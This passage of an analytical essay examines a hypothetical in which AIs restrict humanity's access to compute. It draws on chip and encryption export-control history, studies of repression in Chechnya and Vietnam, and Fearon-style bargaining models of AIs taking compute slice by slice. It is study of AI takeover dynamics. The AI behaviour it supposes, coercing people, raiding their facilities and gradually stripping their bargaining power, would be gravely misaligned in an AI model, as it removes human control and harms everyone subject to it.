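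In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill calls for periodic audits rather than surprise ones, which could give smugglers time to move the evidence. Rehman has no legal training, but the alleged dummy servers suggest the worry is sensible.

The bill gained support in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly stepped down. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that he left after news of a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the US government suspects of helping China get restricted chips. Lawmakers from both parties called for tougher rules, while Chinese AI companies hurried to rent chips abroad before Congress could act.

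On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, whose committee oversees export controls, backed adding the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defense bill. One of the other two would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Scott's approval was the last the three bills needed to be included, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The three bills had not become law by December 4, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

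*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that lawmakers were already moving in July to put three export control bills into the defense bill, so the scandal did not produce these proposals. As in the voting example, stricter enforcement had already been proposed when enough people became dissatisfied with the existing rules.

### Did the denial speed up Chinese chipmaking?

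A government that can't buy chips can also try to make its own. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the export controls have made limited progress toward slowing Chinese AI and advanced chipmaking but have clearly accelerated China's drive for self-reliance. China would probably have spent heavily on chipmaking anyway, though, because it adopted a national plan for a world-leading chip industry in 2014, eight years before the main controls.

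Heavy spending also doesn't guarantee enough good chips. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, reportedly aimed to produce 400,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI judged this supply still too small for training the largest models, because many developers had to share it and many of the chips had defects. Some of Huawei's progress also came from evasion. According to the Congressional Research Service, it used intermediary companies to have TSMC make chips for it in Taiwan.

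American policymakers drew opposite conclusions from China's progress. Some wanted to sell China more chips so that its companies would keep depending on American suppliers, while others wanted to restrict the machines that make chips. Business Standard's *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools* (2026) reports that the chairs of two House committees called for tighter limits on these machines in February 2026, as China appeared to be making breakthroughs. A bill to pressure allied countries into adopting such limits is now part of the defense package.

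Loosening export controls may not restore China's earlier dependence on American chips. After the United States allowed H20 sales again, China restricted imports of the chip. Nvidia has also stopped selling the H200 in China and has told investors to expect no revenue from the country, although it still sells some less advanced chips there.

### How the encryption controls ended

In the early 1990s, the US government controlled exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Ordinary software that used encryption was easy to export only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possible keys. Americans could use any encryption they liked within the country.

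In 1991, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free email encryption program, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but dropped the case in 1996 without bringing charges. The next year, PGP's supporters exported a newer version legally by printing its source code in books, which the export rules didn't cover, and scanning the pages in Europe.

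At first, the government tried to extend its control. In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but leave copies of the keys with government agencies. Few people bought phones that used it, and in 1994 the AT&T researcher Matt Blaze found a way to keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. In 1997, at the FBI's urging, the House Intelligence Committee backed a bill that would have required encryption sold within the United States to give the police access. Another House committee voted down a similar proposal that same month. Evasion of an export rule had nearly led to controls on law-abiding Americans.

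Opponents also went to court. In 1995, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued for the right to publish an encryption program. A federal judge ruled the next year that source code was speech protected by the Constitution, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999, though other judges had sided with the government in similar cases.

American software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999, and more than half the members of the House cosponsored a bill to relax the export rules. Weak encryption had also become hard to justify. In 1998, a privacy group built a machine for under $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in less than three days.

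In January 2000, the US government allowed companies to export encryption of any strength to most foreign buyers after a single review, but it kept trying to read encrypted messages. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the National Security Agency had secretly worked to weaken commercial encryption.

### Why the two disputes went different ways

The encryption controls hurt people with a lot of political influence. Software companies lost foreign sales, and the government's plans for access would have affected the privacy of every American who used encryption. The chip controls mostly affect Nvidia and foreign buyers. Few American voters want to buy data center chips, so most would hardly notice a tracking requirement.

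The evaders also had different allies. Zimmermann and Bernstein were Americans who could appeal to voters and the courts. Chinese AI companies can't vote in the United States, so they have depended on their own government's bargaining power and on Nvidia's commercial interests. This worked quite well for a while. In 2025, Nvidia and the White House got an earlier chip bill removed from the defense package. But Nvidia cared about Chinese access only as a source of sales. On November 30, 2026, with Congress threatening stricter rules, it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to install software that can track the chips for government audits.

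How openly people broke the rules also mattered, but more visible violations didn't lead to stricter enforcement. People who broke the encryption rules often did so openly and looked like they were defending free speech. Chip smugglers hid their activity, so the public learned of it mostly through indictments describing huge sums and fake paperwork. This kind of evasion makes voters in Volokh's group 2 want a crackdown.

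Stricter enforcement was also more likely to work against chip smuggling than against the spread of PGP. Once one copy of PGP had left the country, anyone abroad could copy it, so seizing other copies would have achieved nothing. Each smuggled chip takes another shipment and another buyer, so even an imperfect crackdown can reduce the number that get through.

Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most, and the chip dispute isn't over. In September 1997, encryption also seemed to be heading toward tighter control, but the government dropped most of its export limits a little over two years later.

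Under AI-imposed limits, hidden data centers would resemble smuggled chips, while research on better training methods would be more like encryption, since nobody can take back a paper that thousands of people have copied. The AIs might decide the research limits were pointless and drop them, or they might demand access to everyone's computers, as the FBI wanted to do in 1997.

People would have no vote among the AIs and perhaps no independent court to appeal to. If enforcement took little effort, few AIs would have a selfish reason to propose repeal. An AI that profited from selling people computing power might argue for looser limits, as Nvidia did, but it might also agree to track its customers if the other AIs threatened to cut off its business.

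## Does coercion reduce resistance or provoke more?

Suppose the restricting AIs raid a secret data center and jail the people who built it. Other builders might give up, or people who had never considered building one might start. Political scientists have spent decades studying how people respond to government force, and they still disagree about which reaction to expect.

### Why studies disagree

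In this research, repression means the force and restrictions that governments use to control their opponents, and dissent means protests, strikes, riots and attacks. Early studies looked for one general effect, but some found that repression reduced dissent and others found that it increased dissent. Lichbach (1987), in *Deterrence or Escalation?*, argued that these findings make sense if opposition groups choose rationally among several methods. When a government punishes peaceful protest more harshly, a group will protest less but use more violence. Its total activity may rise or fall, depending on how far the government also accommodates the group. Lichbach argued that consistent policies reduce dissent and inconsistent ones increase it.

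Suppose people who object to the compute limits spend 60 hours a week on lawsuits and protests and 40 on secret research. The AIs start jailing protesters, so open activity falls to 10 hours and secret research rises to 70. Someone who counted only protests would conclude that coercion had nearly ended the resistance, while counting only secret projects would suggest that it had backfired. Total activity has fallen from 100 hours to 80, but the AIs may be worse off because secret research, unlike a lawsuit, could produce a rival AI.

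Moore (1998), in *Repression and Dissent*, tested three theories of how dissidents respond to repression. The data supported the theory that dissidents switch between violent and nonviolent methods when the government punishes one of them. The data did not support the theories that the type of government determines the response, or that repression reduces dissent at first and increases it later.

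A researcher who compares recorded protests with recorded repression will also miss the protests that repression prevented. A government that bans gatherings and arrests organizers may prevent most protests, leaving only those by unusually determined groups in the record. In other places, people stay home because they expect a crackdown, so there is neither a protest nor a crackdown to record.

Ritter and Conrad (2016), in *Preventing and Responding to Dissent*, used rainfall to get around part of the problem. Rain keeps some protesters at home, but police follow orders in any weather, so changes in protest caused by rain can show how governments react to protest itself. Ritter and Conrad combined daily rainfall with records of dissent and repression in African provinces from 1990 to 2012 and in US states from 1974 to 1995.

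A simple comparison for Africa, without the rainfall method, suggests that dissent brings repression, with an estimated effect of 0.23. With the method, the effect is 0.27 in African democracies, where governments do less to prevent protest in advance, and 0.002 in the other countries, which is practically nothing. (These figures come from a correction by Ritter and Monroe (2024), the same two researchers, which fixed two errors and left the conclusions unchanged.)

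The study measures how governments respond to dissent, not how dissidents respond to force, so it bears most directly on the third link, from resistance to tighter control. That link looks weaker where prevention is already heavy. Ritter and Conrad argue that a government whose repression has just failed against a determined group has no obvious next move. Some governments repress harder and others make concessions. AIs that had already restricted people heavily might also do either.

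### Shelled villages in Chechnya

Governments usually use force where they expect trouble, so a place that is violent after the army arrives may have been violent before. Researchers therefore look for cases in which chance decided where force was used. Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, found one in Chechnya, a region of southern Russia where separatists were fighting a guerrilla war.

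Lyall studied 159 Russian artillery strikes on or near populated places between June 2000 and December 2005, which killed at least 265 people. About 70 percent of the shelling came from a base whose crews fired at random times, without evidence of enemy movement, to make travel dangerous for insurgents. Drunkenness and accidents at a second base caused most of the rest. One Russian commander said that soldiers "get drunk as pigs, lob out a few shells" and then claim combat pay.

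The Russians shelled 73 of the 147 populated places within range. For each strike, Lyall paired the shelled village with a similar one that had not been shelled, matching them on factors including population, poverty, terrain, nearby Russian troops and recent fighting. He compared insurgent attacks in the 90 days before the strike with those in the 90 days after it.

| | Average attacks, 90 days before | Average attacks, 90 days after |
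|---|---|---|
| Shelled villages | 2.11 | 1.50 |
| Similar villages without shelling | 2.15 | 2.05 |

Attacks fell by 0.61 in the shelled villages and by 0.10 in the others. The difference of 0.51 is about 24 percent of the original level and amounts to roughly 81 fewer attacks across all the strikes, with a margin of error from 28 to 136.

Lyall found no sign that the insurgents had just moved to the next village. Attacks near the shelled villages fell by about 7 percent, and attacks near the comparison villages by about 6 percent. The insurgents also don't seem to have been waiting for a better moment, because their first attack after a strike was most likely to come within two weeks and became less likely after that.

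Lyall calls random violence against civilians morally abhorrent and warns against using a 90-day result to predict how a war will end. The study also can't show whether a gentler policy would have reduced attacks even more, because the Russians didn't try one.

### Bombed hamlets in Vietnam

*Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) reached the opposite conclusion about American bombing in South Vietnam. Its element of chance was rounding. From 1969, US advisers regularly answered 169 questions about the security, politics and economy of each hamlet. A computer turned the answers into 19 scores between 1 and 5, rounded each to a whole number, and combined them into one security rating. Because 4.4999 became 4 and 4.5001 became 5, two nearly identical hamlets could receive different ratings. Air force planners saw only the final rating, which they considered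 along with other factors when choosing targets.

Hamlets just below a cutoff were bombed more often in the next quarter. The share of months with a strike near people's homes averaged 28 percent, and it was 5.4 percentage points higher for these hamlets than for those just above the cutoff. The gap did not appear after the 1969 trial of the system, when the computer calculated the ratings but planners never received them. This is good evidence that the ratings caused the difference.

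Dell and Querubin then estimated the effect of raising a hamlet's bombing from none to the average amount over the rest of the American war. The chance that its village had an active squad of Viet Cong guerrillas (the communist insurgents) rose by 27 percentage points, compared with a sample average of 38 percent. These squads consisted of local people, so the insurgents had gained recruits rather than just moved in from elsewhere. The chance of an insurgent attack in a given month rose by 9 points. The local government became 25 points less likely to collect taxes regularly, and access to a primary school fell by 16 points.

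These estimates apply to hamlets that the planners bombed because of a low rating. Where the planners had detailed intelligence about an important target, they would have bombed it whatever its rating. The study therefore shows the effect of force used by an army that knows little about whom it is hitting.

### Could both results be right?

The most obvious difference between the studies is their duration. Lyall followed villages for 90 days, while most of Dell and Querubin's results cover the years until the Americans withdrew. Duration might explain only part of the disagreement. Fear could suppress attacks for a few months before anger brings new recruits, but security in the Vietnamese hamlets was already worse in the quarter after the bombing, a period about as long as Lyall's.

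Precision doesn't explain the studies' opposite results either, because both armies often hit people at random. Nor does the choice of what to measure, since both studies counted attacks.

The insurgents' strength is a more promising explanation. Russia had nearly 80,000 soldiers in an area the size of New Jersey, and the number of Chechen fighters fell from more than 10,000 at the start of the war to between 500 and 750 by 2005. Lyall suggests that shelling can turn villagers against insurgents who attract fire and can't protect anyone. A weak group that depends on its neighbors for food and shelter may then have to limit its attacks. In Vietnam, villagers who wanted revenge could join a strong organization. The Viet Cong had the backing of a communist state to the north and supporters throughout the South Vietnamese army, and the Soviet Union warned their headquarters about approaching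 bombers.

The effect may also depend on the amount of force. *Repression Works (Just Not in Moderation)* uses data from Chechnya and 71 countries to argue that repression increases opposition at low and moderate levels but reduces it at extreme levels, once rebels can no longer replace their losses. This could explain Chechnya, but the United States dropped about 500 pounds of explosives for every resident of South Vietnam, and the insurgency still grew where the bombs fell. The threshold would have to be far higher in some wars than in others. The paper's threshold does vary, but nobody can locate it beforehand, so it is not much help in predicting what force will do.

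The effect of force may also depend on who uses it. Dell and Querubin cite research from Afghanistan in which people harmed by US-backed forces became more supportive of the Taliban, while harm by the Taliban did not shift support equally in the other direction. AIs would presumably seem at least as foreign as an occupying army. But many Chechens also saw the Russians as foreign occupiers, and attacks in Chechnya still fell.

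Two wars are too few to show which explanation is correct. The strength of the insurgents fits both results best. If that explanation is right, harsh, careless force can suppress weak resistance for a while but tends to strengthen resistance that people can easily join.

### What newer research adds

Researchers still disagree about the effect of repression. *Collective Action Under Repressive Conditions* (2025), a review of the field, cites studies that link repression to more collective action, less action, or no change, and some that find the direction of the effect depends on the amount of repression. Researchers call these mixed results the repression paradox.

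Studies of Zimbabwe have reached different conclusions about whether repression deters dissent. In a 2012 evidence review, START, a terrorism research center at the University of Maryland, judged that coercion mostly increases violence or makes groups change tactics, but that consistently brutal governments can deter their opponents. It cited Zimbabwe as one example of such deterrence. *Repression and Dissent in Moments of Uncertainty* later found, using surveys, that repression there made opposition supporters and people without a party more willing to act, even though they thought the risk had increased. Between the two studies, longtime ruler Robert Mugabe fell from power. His successor allowed more freedom before the 2018 election and then cracked down after it. Lichbach's theory predicts more dissent after such a reversal, so the two findings may not conflict.

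The type of force seems to matter too. *The Backlash Effect of State Coercion* (Castro, 2024) found that protest in Chile in 2019 increased after arrests and beatings but decreased after police used rubber bullets. Castro attributes this to how many people each method affected and how badly it hurt them. This is a correlation from one country, and the police may have chosen different methods for different crowds.

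Other researchers have studied dissent that never happens. Andirin, Neggers and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance of Repression*, distinguish between breaking up a protest and preventing one, and show in a model that prevention makes protest harder to predict. Nandong, in *State surveillance and collective dissent*, argues that surveillance can stimulate dissent as well as frighten people. Fewer studies examine what happens when a government responds to protest without force, which is the subject of *The forgotten protest dynamics* (2026).

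### What would matter under a compute denial

Punishment deters people only if they can avoid it by obeying. Suppose anyone who builds a secret data center has a 30 percent chance of going to prison and anyone who obeys has a 2 percent chance. But if the AIs punish the whole town whenever they find one, the risk for people who obey might rise to 25 percent, and obeying would protect them very little. Some might join the builders, who could at least warn them about raids.

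American leaflets in Vietnam told villagers that they could save themselves by asking the Viet Cong to leave. Unarmed villagers couldn't make armed guerrillas leave, so they couldn't earn safety by cooperating. The US Marines relied less on heavy weapons than the Army did, placed small units in villages and ran development projects. Dell and Querubin compared hamlets on either side of the boundary between the Marines' region and the Army's. Hamlets on the Marine side suffered fewer attacks and their residents had better opinions of the Americans, although the two regions may have differed in other ways. *The Political Economy of Death Squads* (1989) argues from theory that carefully targeted violence can reduce active support for an opposition.

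AIs that could identify the builders of a secret site could be far more selective than an artillery crew, so Chechnya and Vietnam are better guides to a period in which AIs couldn't identify the builders.

AIs also have a selfish reason to allow lawful opposition. A protest outside a data center does them little harm, but jailing protesters might drive some underground to help build hidden data centers, which could do much more. Most protesters can't train an AI model, which limits this risk, but they could sabotage equipment or stop reporting their neighbors.

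But outlets can have the opposite effect. Ritter argues in *Conflict Processes and Courts* that courts meant to restrain repression may invite more of it, because people who expect a court to protect them are more willing to challenge the government. If the AIs allowed lawsuits and later stopped tolerating them, people might be worse off than if the AIs had never allowed them.

The Vietnamese result may also overstate how much backlash could help people who want to build AI. An angry villager could join the local guerrillas with a rifle, but building AI requires chips. A raid that seizes a group's chips reduces what it can do even if the raid doubles its number of volunteers. Backlash would therefore be more likely to increase sabotage and noncooperation than the number of rival AIs.

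### Could anything count against the ratchet?

Controls could tighten whether coercion works or fails. When coercion fails, the people using it may decide that they used too little. American commanders in Vietnam reached this conclusion when heavy firepower did not end the war as quickly as they expected. The system for rating hamlets' security also increased the use of force, without anyone making that judgment. Bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its rating the next quarter and led to more bombing.

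When coercion works, authorities have a tested method that they can use again. They may not notice when they no longer need it, because controls that prevent nearly all resistance also prevent them from learning that people have become harmless. Suppose the AIs think there is a 50 percent chance that a town wants to build a rival AI. If the town does want to and there are no controls, the AIs have an 80 percent chance of seeing an attempt within a year. A quiet year should then lower their suspicion from 50 to 17 percent. If strict controls reduce the chance of an attempt to 4 percent, a quiet year lowers their suspicion only to 49 percent, because the town would probably have been quiet whether or not it wanted a rival AI.

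Chechnya may be an example of force that outlasted its purpose. Lyall's data include 29 strikes in 2001 and 30 in 2005, when the insurgency was much smaller. But much of this shelling followed a fixed routine or came from drunken crews, so it is weak evidence of how commanders respond to success.

The ratchet claim is that controls seldom loosen and that each step makes the next one easier to impose. Either part could be false, so the claim can be refuted even if controls tighten both when resistance grows and when it shrinks. It would be impossible to refute if its supporters treated every reaction to coercion as confirmation.

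Under the Vietnamese rating system, hamlets just above a cutoff received less bombing, became safer, scored better the next time, and then received less bombing again. The feedback reinforced whatever was already happening, so it could reduce force as well as increase it. This differs from a ratchet, in which a bad rating would bring more bombing but a good one would never bring less.

The ratchet claim would be doubtful if authorities often lifted controls after a quiet period, when they could easily have kept them, and did not restore them after the next violation. Anyone testing this would have to decide beforehand which controls count and how long they must stay lifted, because otherwise a defender of the claim could call any relaxation temporary. The end of most American limits on exporting encryption looks like a counterexample, but it may not be one if the test counts all government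 efforts to read private messages rather than export rules alone, because the National Security Agency worked secretly against encryption.

Governments have sometimes loosened controls, as when they ended wartime rationing and relaxed chip controls. Loosening may still be much rarer than tightening, but showing that would require counting many cases, including ones in which nothing dramatic happened. Under AI-imposed limits, one early test would be whether the AIs stopped inspecting towns after five years without a violation, and whether they still left those towns alone after finding a secret data center in a neighboring town.

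## Why would losing compute weaken people in every later bargain?

Controls could tighten even if people and the restricting AIs understood each other perfectly. Compute can run the defenses, weapons and rival AI systems that would make the other side hesitate. People who give up compute, unlike people who give up a beach, therefore have less to bargain with next time, so one concession can lead to another.

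Land often works the same way, since a state that gains territory can use it to support a larger army. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modeled such bargains between two states. In the model, the weaker side can lose everything without a battle, but under some conditions its losses stop.

### One slice at a time

Imagine that the AIs and people divide the world's compute again and again. Let *x* be the share of the AIs, the stronger side, which leaves people with 1 − *x*. Each round has the same steps:

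1. The AIs announce a new division.
2. People either accept it or go to war.
3. If people accept, each side uses its share for the round, and the new division sets the odds in any war next round.

The winner of a war keeps everything forever. If people fight as soon as the AIs make a demand, their odds of winning still depend on the old division of compute, because the AIs have not had time to turn their gain into strength. If people accept the demand, their odds will be worse when the next one comes.

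The result depends on two more numbers. The first, *c*, is what people lose by fighting a war, whether or not they win it. The second, the discount factor *d*, is how much they value the next round compared with this one. If having all the compute for one round is worth 1 and *d* is 0.9, then having it all next round is worth 0.9 today, having it the round after that is worth 0.81, and having it in every round from now on is worth 10. In this example *c* is 1, so people lose as much by fighting a war as they would gain from one round's use of all the compute.

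In the simplest version, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the compute. Suppose the AIs have 60 percent and demand one more percentage point. People have two options:

- If they fight now, they have a 40 percent chance of getting 10 and they lose 1 either way, so they can expect 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3.
- If they accept, they get 0.39 this round and can still fight in the next. That later fight would be worth 0.39 × 10 − 1 = 2.9, or 2.61 today, so they can expect 0.39 + 2.61 = 3.

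People do no worse by accepting, so they accept. If the AIs demanded two points, accepting would be worth only 0.38 + 0.9 × 2.8 = 2.9, and people would fight, so the AIs demand exactly one. In the next round the AIs have 61 percent, and they can take another point by the same calculation.

For the general formula, let *x*′ be the AIs' new share. Fighting now is worth (1 − *x*)/(1 − *d*) − *c* to people. Accepting is worth (1 − *x*′) + *d*[(1 − *x*′)/(1 − *d*) − *c*], which simplifies to (1 − *x*′)/(1 − *d*) − *dc*. The two are equal when *x*′ − *x* = *c*(1 − *d*)², which is 0.01 with these numbers. Putting off a war for one round saves people *c*(1 − *d*), or 0.1, and one percent of the compute forever is also worth 0.1. So each slice is the most compute that people would give up to put off war for one more round.

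The AIs go from 60 to 100 percent in 40 rounds by gaining one percentage point a round. Strategists use the term "salami tactics" for taking a series of gains, each too small for the other side to fight over.

People would lose all their compute sooner than the formula implies. After 30 rounds they would have a tenth of the compute, and a war would be worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 to them, the same as surrender. The AIs could then take the rest in round 31.

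People can reasonably give in, because the whole series of concessions is worth 3 to them, the same as a war. It is worth that much because the worst losses come late and count for little today. The AIs get the other 7. A war would have given them 6, minus whatever they lost in the fighting, so they get the entire gain from avoiding it.

Now suppose the two sides were dividing beaches, which have no effect on who would win a war. The AIs' chance of winning would stay at 60 percent. The AIs would immediately increase their share of the beaches by ten points, to 70 percent, and stop there, because people would rather fight than accept less than 30 percent forever. With compute, people give up much less in the first round because they know that each concession will weaken them. After ten rounds they have lost as large a share of the compute as they would have lost of the beaches in the first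 round, and they continue to lose more.

The AIs can take larger slices if a war would hurt people more or if people care less about the future. The AIs could take two points a round if *c* were 2, or four if *c* were still 1 but *d* were 0.8. Comfortable people have more to lose in a war, and a government that plans only as far as the next election has a low *d*, so both might lose compute faster than the example suggests.

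A round lasts as long as the stronger side needs to turn a gain into strength. That might take years with land, but only the months needed to train a new model with chips. Shorter rounds would bring *d* closer to 1 and make each slice smaller, so they would not necessarily speed up the loss.

Taking a slice uses no resources in Fearon's model, but enforcing a real restriction would. One percent of the compute forever is worth 0.1 to the AIs, so they would have little reason to begin if imposing each new restriction used resources worth 0.15.

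### When the losses speed up, and when they stop

A side's chance of winning might be more or less sensitive to compute than in this example. Fearon measures this with a slope, the number of percentage points a side's chance of winning rises when its share of the resource rises by one point. A conflict is offense-dominant if the slope is above 1 and defense-dominant if it is below 1, at least near an even split.

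Jervis used these terms differently, to describe whether attacking is easier than defending. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also uses "offence-defence balance" for the relative advantage of attackers and defenders, and treats how to steer it toward safety as an open question. Attackers could have a large advantage even in a war whose odds barely depended on compute, so evidence about one meaning does not settle the other.

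With a slope of 1.5, AIs that have 60 percent of the compute have a 65 percent chance of winning, and they are certain to win once they have 83 percent. With a slope of 0.5, their chance is 55 percent when they have 60 percent of the compute and only 70 percent when they have 90 percent. The table shows how the AIs' share changes from a starting point of 60 percent, with *c* at 1 and *d* at 0.9.

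| Round | Slope 1 | Slope 1.5 (offense-dominant) | Slope 0.5 (defense-dominant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 percent | 60 percent | 60 percent |
| 5 | 65 percent | 66 percent | 64 percent |
| 10 | 70 percent | 72 percent | 66 percent |
| 15 | 75 percent | 80 percent | 68 percent |
| 18 | 78 percent | 100 percent | 68 percent |
| 40 | 100 percent | 100 percent | 70 percent |

When the slope is 1.5, the first gain is only slightly more than one point. But that gain improves the AIs' odds by half as much again, so people are in a worse position to refuse the next demand. By round 16 the AIs take 1.7 points at a time. After round 17 people have no chance of winning, and in round 18 they give up what is left. (They would really surrender a few rounds earlier, for the same reason as before.)

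When the slope is 0.5, people lose compute faster than they lose the ability to fight for it. The AIs' gains shrink, and their share never passes 70 percent. At 70 percent, keeping the remaining 30 percent forever is worth 3 to people. Fighting with a 40 percent chance of winning is also worth 3 (0.4 × 10 − 1), so any further demand would make war the better choice.

Defense dominance can even reverse the process. If the AIs began with 90 percent of the compute, people could expect a payoff of 1 from keeping their 10 percent forever and 2 from a war. The AIs would therefore have to give compute back, a little each round, until their share had fallen to 70 percent. Controls would then loosen even though nobody's goals had changed.

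To protect the weaker side, Fearon's condition requires the slope to be less than 1 − 2*c*(1 − *d*), which is 0.8 here. At 0.9, people would still lose everything, though more slowly than at 1.

The outcome also depends on who makes the proposals. In the example, the AIs announce each division and people can only accept or fight. If the slope is exactly 1, who proposes is decisive, because neither side would ever rather fight than keep what it has, and the proposer can exploit that. If people made the offers, they would take the slices instead. With a slope of 0.5, the proposer's advantage is limited. If a war would harm both sides equally, the AIs' share would settle between 30 and 70 percent under almost any procedure, provided that neither side began with almost nothing.

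So the claim that each restriction makes the next one easier holds clearly only under offense dominance. With a slope of 1, the hundredth slice of compute is as hard to take as the first, though it is a larger share of what people have left. With a low slope, taking each slice makes the next one harder to take.

None of these cases involves fighting, broken promises or mistrust. Both sides know their odds in a war and what it would do to them, and nobody misinterprets anything. This kind of ratchet therefore does not need a spiral of mistrust, and reassurance would not stop it.

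Hirshleifer, Boldrin and Levine (2009) reached a similar conclusion in *The Slippery Slope of Concession*. If both sides have the same information and value the future equally, the likely loser can always avoid a wasteful conflict by making a series of small concessions. People and AIs might not meet either condition. The peace could also break down if one concession suddenly changed the odds of winning, since people might then prefer to resist early.

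### Which case does compute resemble?

Nobody has measured how the odds in a war between people and AIs would depend on compute, but some evidence comes from contests in which researchers can count the compute each side used.

A slope of 1 would make sense if more compute meant more independent attempts at the same problem. Suppose two sides are each trying to design the best missile defense, and every chip produces one independent design. A side with 60 percent of the chips will have the best design 60 percent of the time. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, proved this for independent attempts in general and measured how four AI agents performed on 14 open-ended problems in programming and machine learning. At first, the agents improved faster than independent attempts would have, but by the largest budgets all four had slowed to below that rate.

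The owner of a lot of compute can get around this slowdown by starting new sessions, so a large lead in compute may be worth more than the slowdown implies. On one of the problems, Liu and colleagues found that three medium-length sessions did better than one long session or ten short ones with the same total compute. An AI with thousands of data centers could run many such sessions, which would bring the slope back toward 1. These were also optimization problems with no opponent, so they resemble an arms race more than a war.

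Board games do have an opponent. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained programs of different sizes to play Connect Four and Pentago, and found that the odds of winning followed the ratio of the two sides' training compute, raised to a power of 0.55. Fearon suggests the same formula for smooth versions of the curves in the model, where the power is the slope at an even split. The slope was higher in Hex. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) gives the rule of thumb that a program needs about twice its opponent's compute to win two games in three, and Neumann and Gros calculate a power of roughly 1.3 from the same data. The next table shows what the AIs' chance of winning would be with these powers.

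| AIs' share of compute | Power 0.55 (Connect Four, Pentago) | Power 1 | Power 1.3 (Hex) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 56 percent | 60 percent | 63 percent |
| 90 percent | 77 percent | 90 percent | 95 percent |
| 99 percent | 93 percent | 99 percent | 99.7 percent |

The games therefore fall on both sides of 1, and Neumann and Gros could not say why they differ. The starting point also matters. With a power of 0.55 and the same *c* and *d* as before, Fearon's equations imply that the AIs' share would settle at about 74 percent from most starting points. But if the AIs already had more than about 97 percent of the compute, people would be too weak to make a war worthwhile, and the AIs could take the rest. People might start in that position if a denial began by confiscating every large data center.

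*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) gives another reason to think that compute matters less as a side gets more of it. It compares a developer whose budget grows about 3.6-fold a year with one that always spends $1,000. Both benefit from better chips and training methods. The rich developer's model pulls ahead at first, but the gap in how well the two models predict text later shrinks, because each further improvement takes far more compute than the last. Gundlach and colleagues are less sure that this would hold in competitive settings or for AIs that learn skills beyond imitating human text.

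Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, use chess to explain why competition affects how much compute people need. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, but beating another chess program may still take a supercomputer. People could eventually run a hospital or guard a town against burglars with AI that uses very little compute. But if they needed a better AI than their opponents had, they could remain behind forever.

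Fogelson and colleagues conclude that if performance stops mattering beyond some level, compute controls only delay a rival. This assumes the rival keeps benefiting from better hardware and methods. If AIs restricted people's research as well as their access to chips, people could lose those benefits and might not catch up even on tasks that need only a modest system.

A lead could also grow without any new demands. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how a state with more compute could improve its AI faster, then use the improved AI to do more research. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers an extreme case where advanced AI makes larger economies grow faster than smaller ones. A country that began with more than half of the world's output could end up with over 99 percent without attacking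 anyone. The essay's main reason for doubt is that other countries could copy the leader's technology, and stopping them would take a large, coordinated effort. In the scenario, the AIs have already agreed to make such an effort, at least for AI research.

However, a weak party may be able to do a lot of damage with little compute. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that militaries increasingly want cheap drones that run on relatively simple AI models and can destroy tanks or aircraft carriers worth far more. If such drones were as effective in a conflict with AIs, people's military power would fall more slowly than their share of compute. But the AIs could build cheap drones too, and many more of them if they had robot factories.

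The evidence doesn't show clearly enough how steeply people's odds fall as they lose compute to predict whether their losses would speed up or stop. It does suggest that the answer depends on what they need the compute for. Losing compute probably hurts their odds less if they only have to make an attack painful than if they have to outthink the AIs.

A bigger problem with applying Fearon's model is that people in the scenario have no realistic chance of winning a war. In the model, people with no chance would get −*c* from fighting and would therefore accept any demand, so the AIs would not need salami tactics. The damage a war would do to the AIs would make no difference either, because people would never choose to fight. So the model fits an earlier period, when people could still win. After that, whatever protection they have must come from what they can withhold or destroy.

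### What a fixed power to harm is worth

Mohseni (2026) examines that kind of leverage in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. Many people hope that humans and AIs will stay on good terms because each will need the other. Mohseni tests this by asking when a bargain would leave people at least as well off as they were before AI existed. Bargaining by itself guarantees people only their disagreement point, which is what they would have if the bargaining failed. That could be worse than what they had before AI, because they might lose land, energy or more to the AI.

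The model treats the AI as a single party, and the result depends on three quantities:

- The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its output that it could still produce without people's help. At 0 it can produce nothing without them, and at 1 it doesn't need them at all.
- The relative cost of conflict, γ, is the damage people could do if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources.
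- The needed share, *h*, is the share of resources that would make people as well off as before AI. Better technology reduces it. If AI made resources ten times as productive in human hands, *h* would be a tenth in the version of the model that Mohseni uses for calculations.

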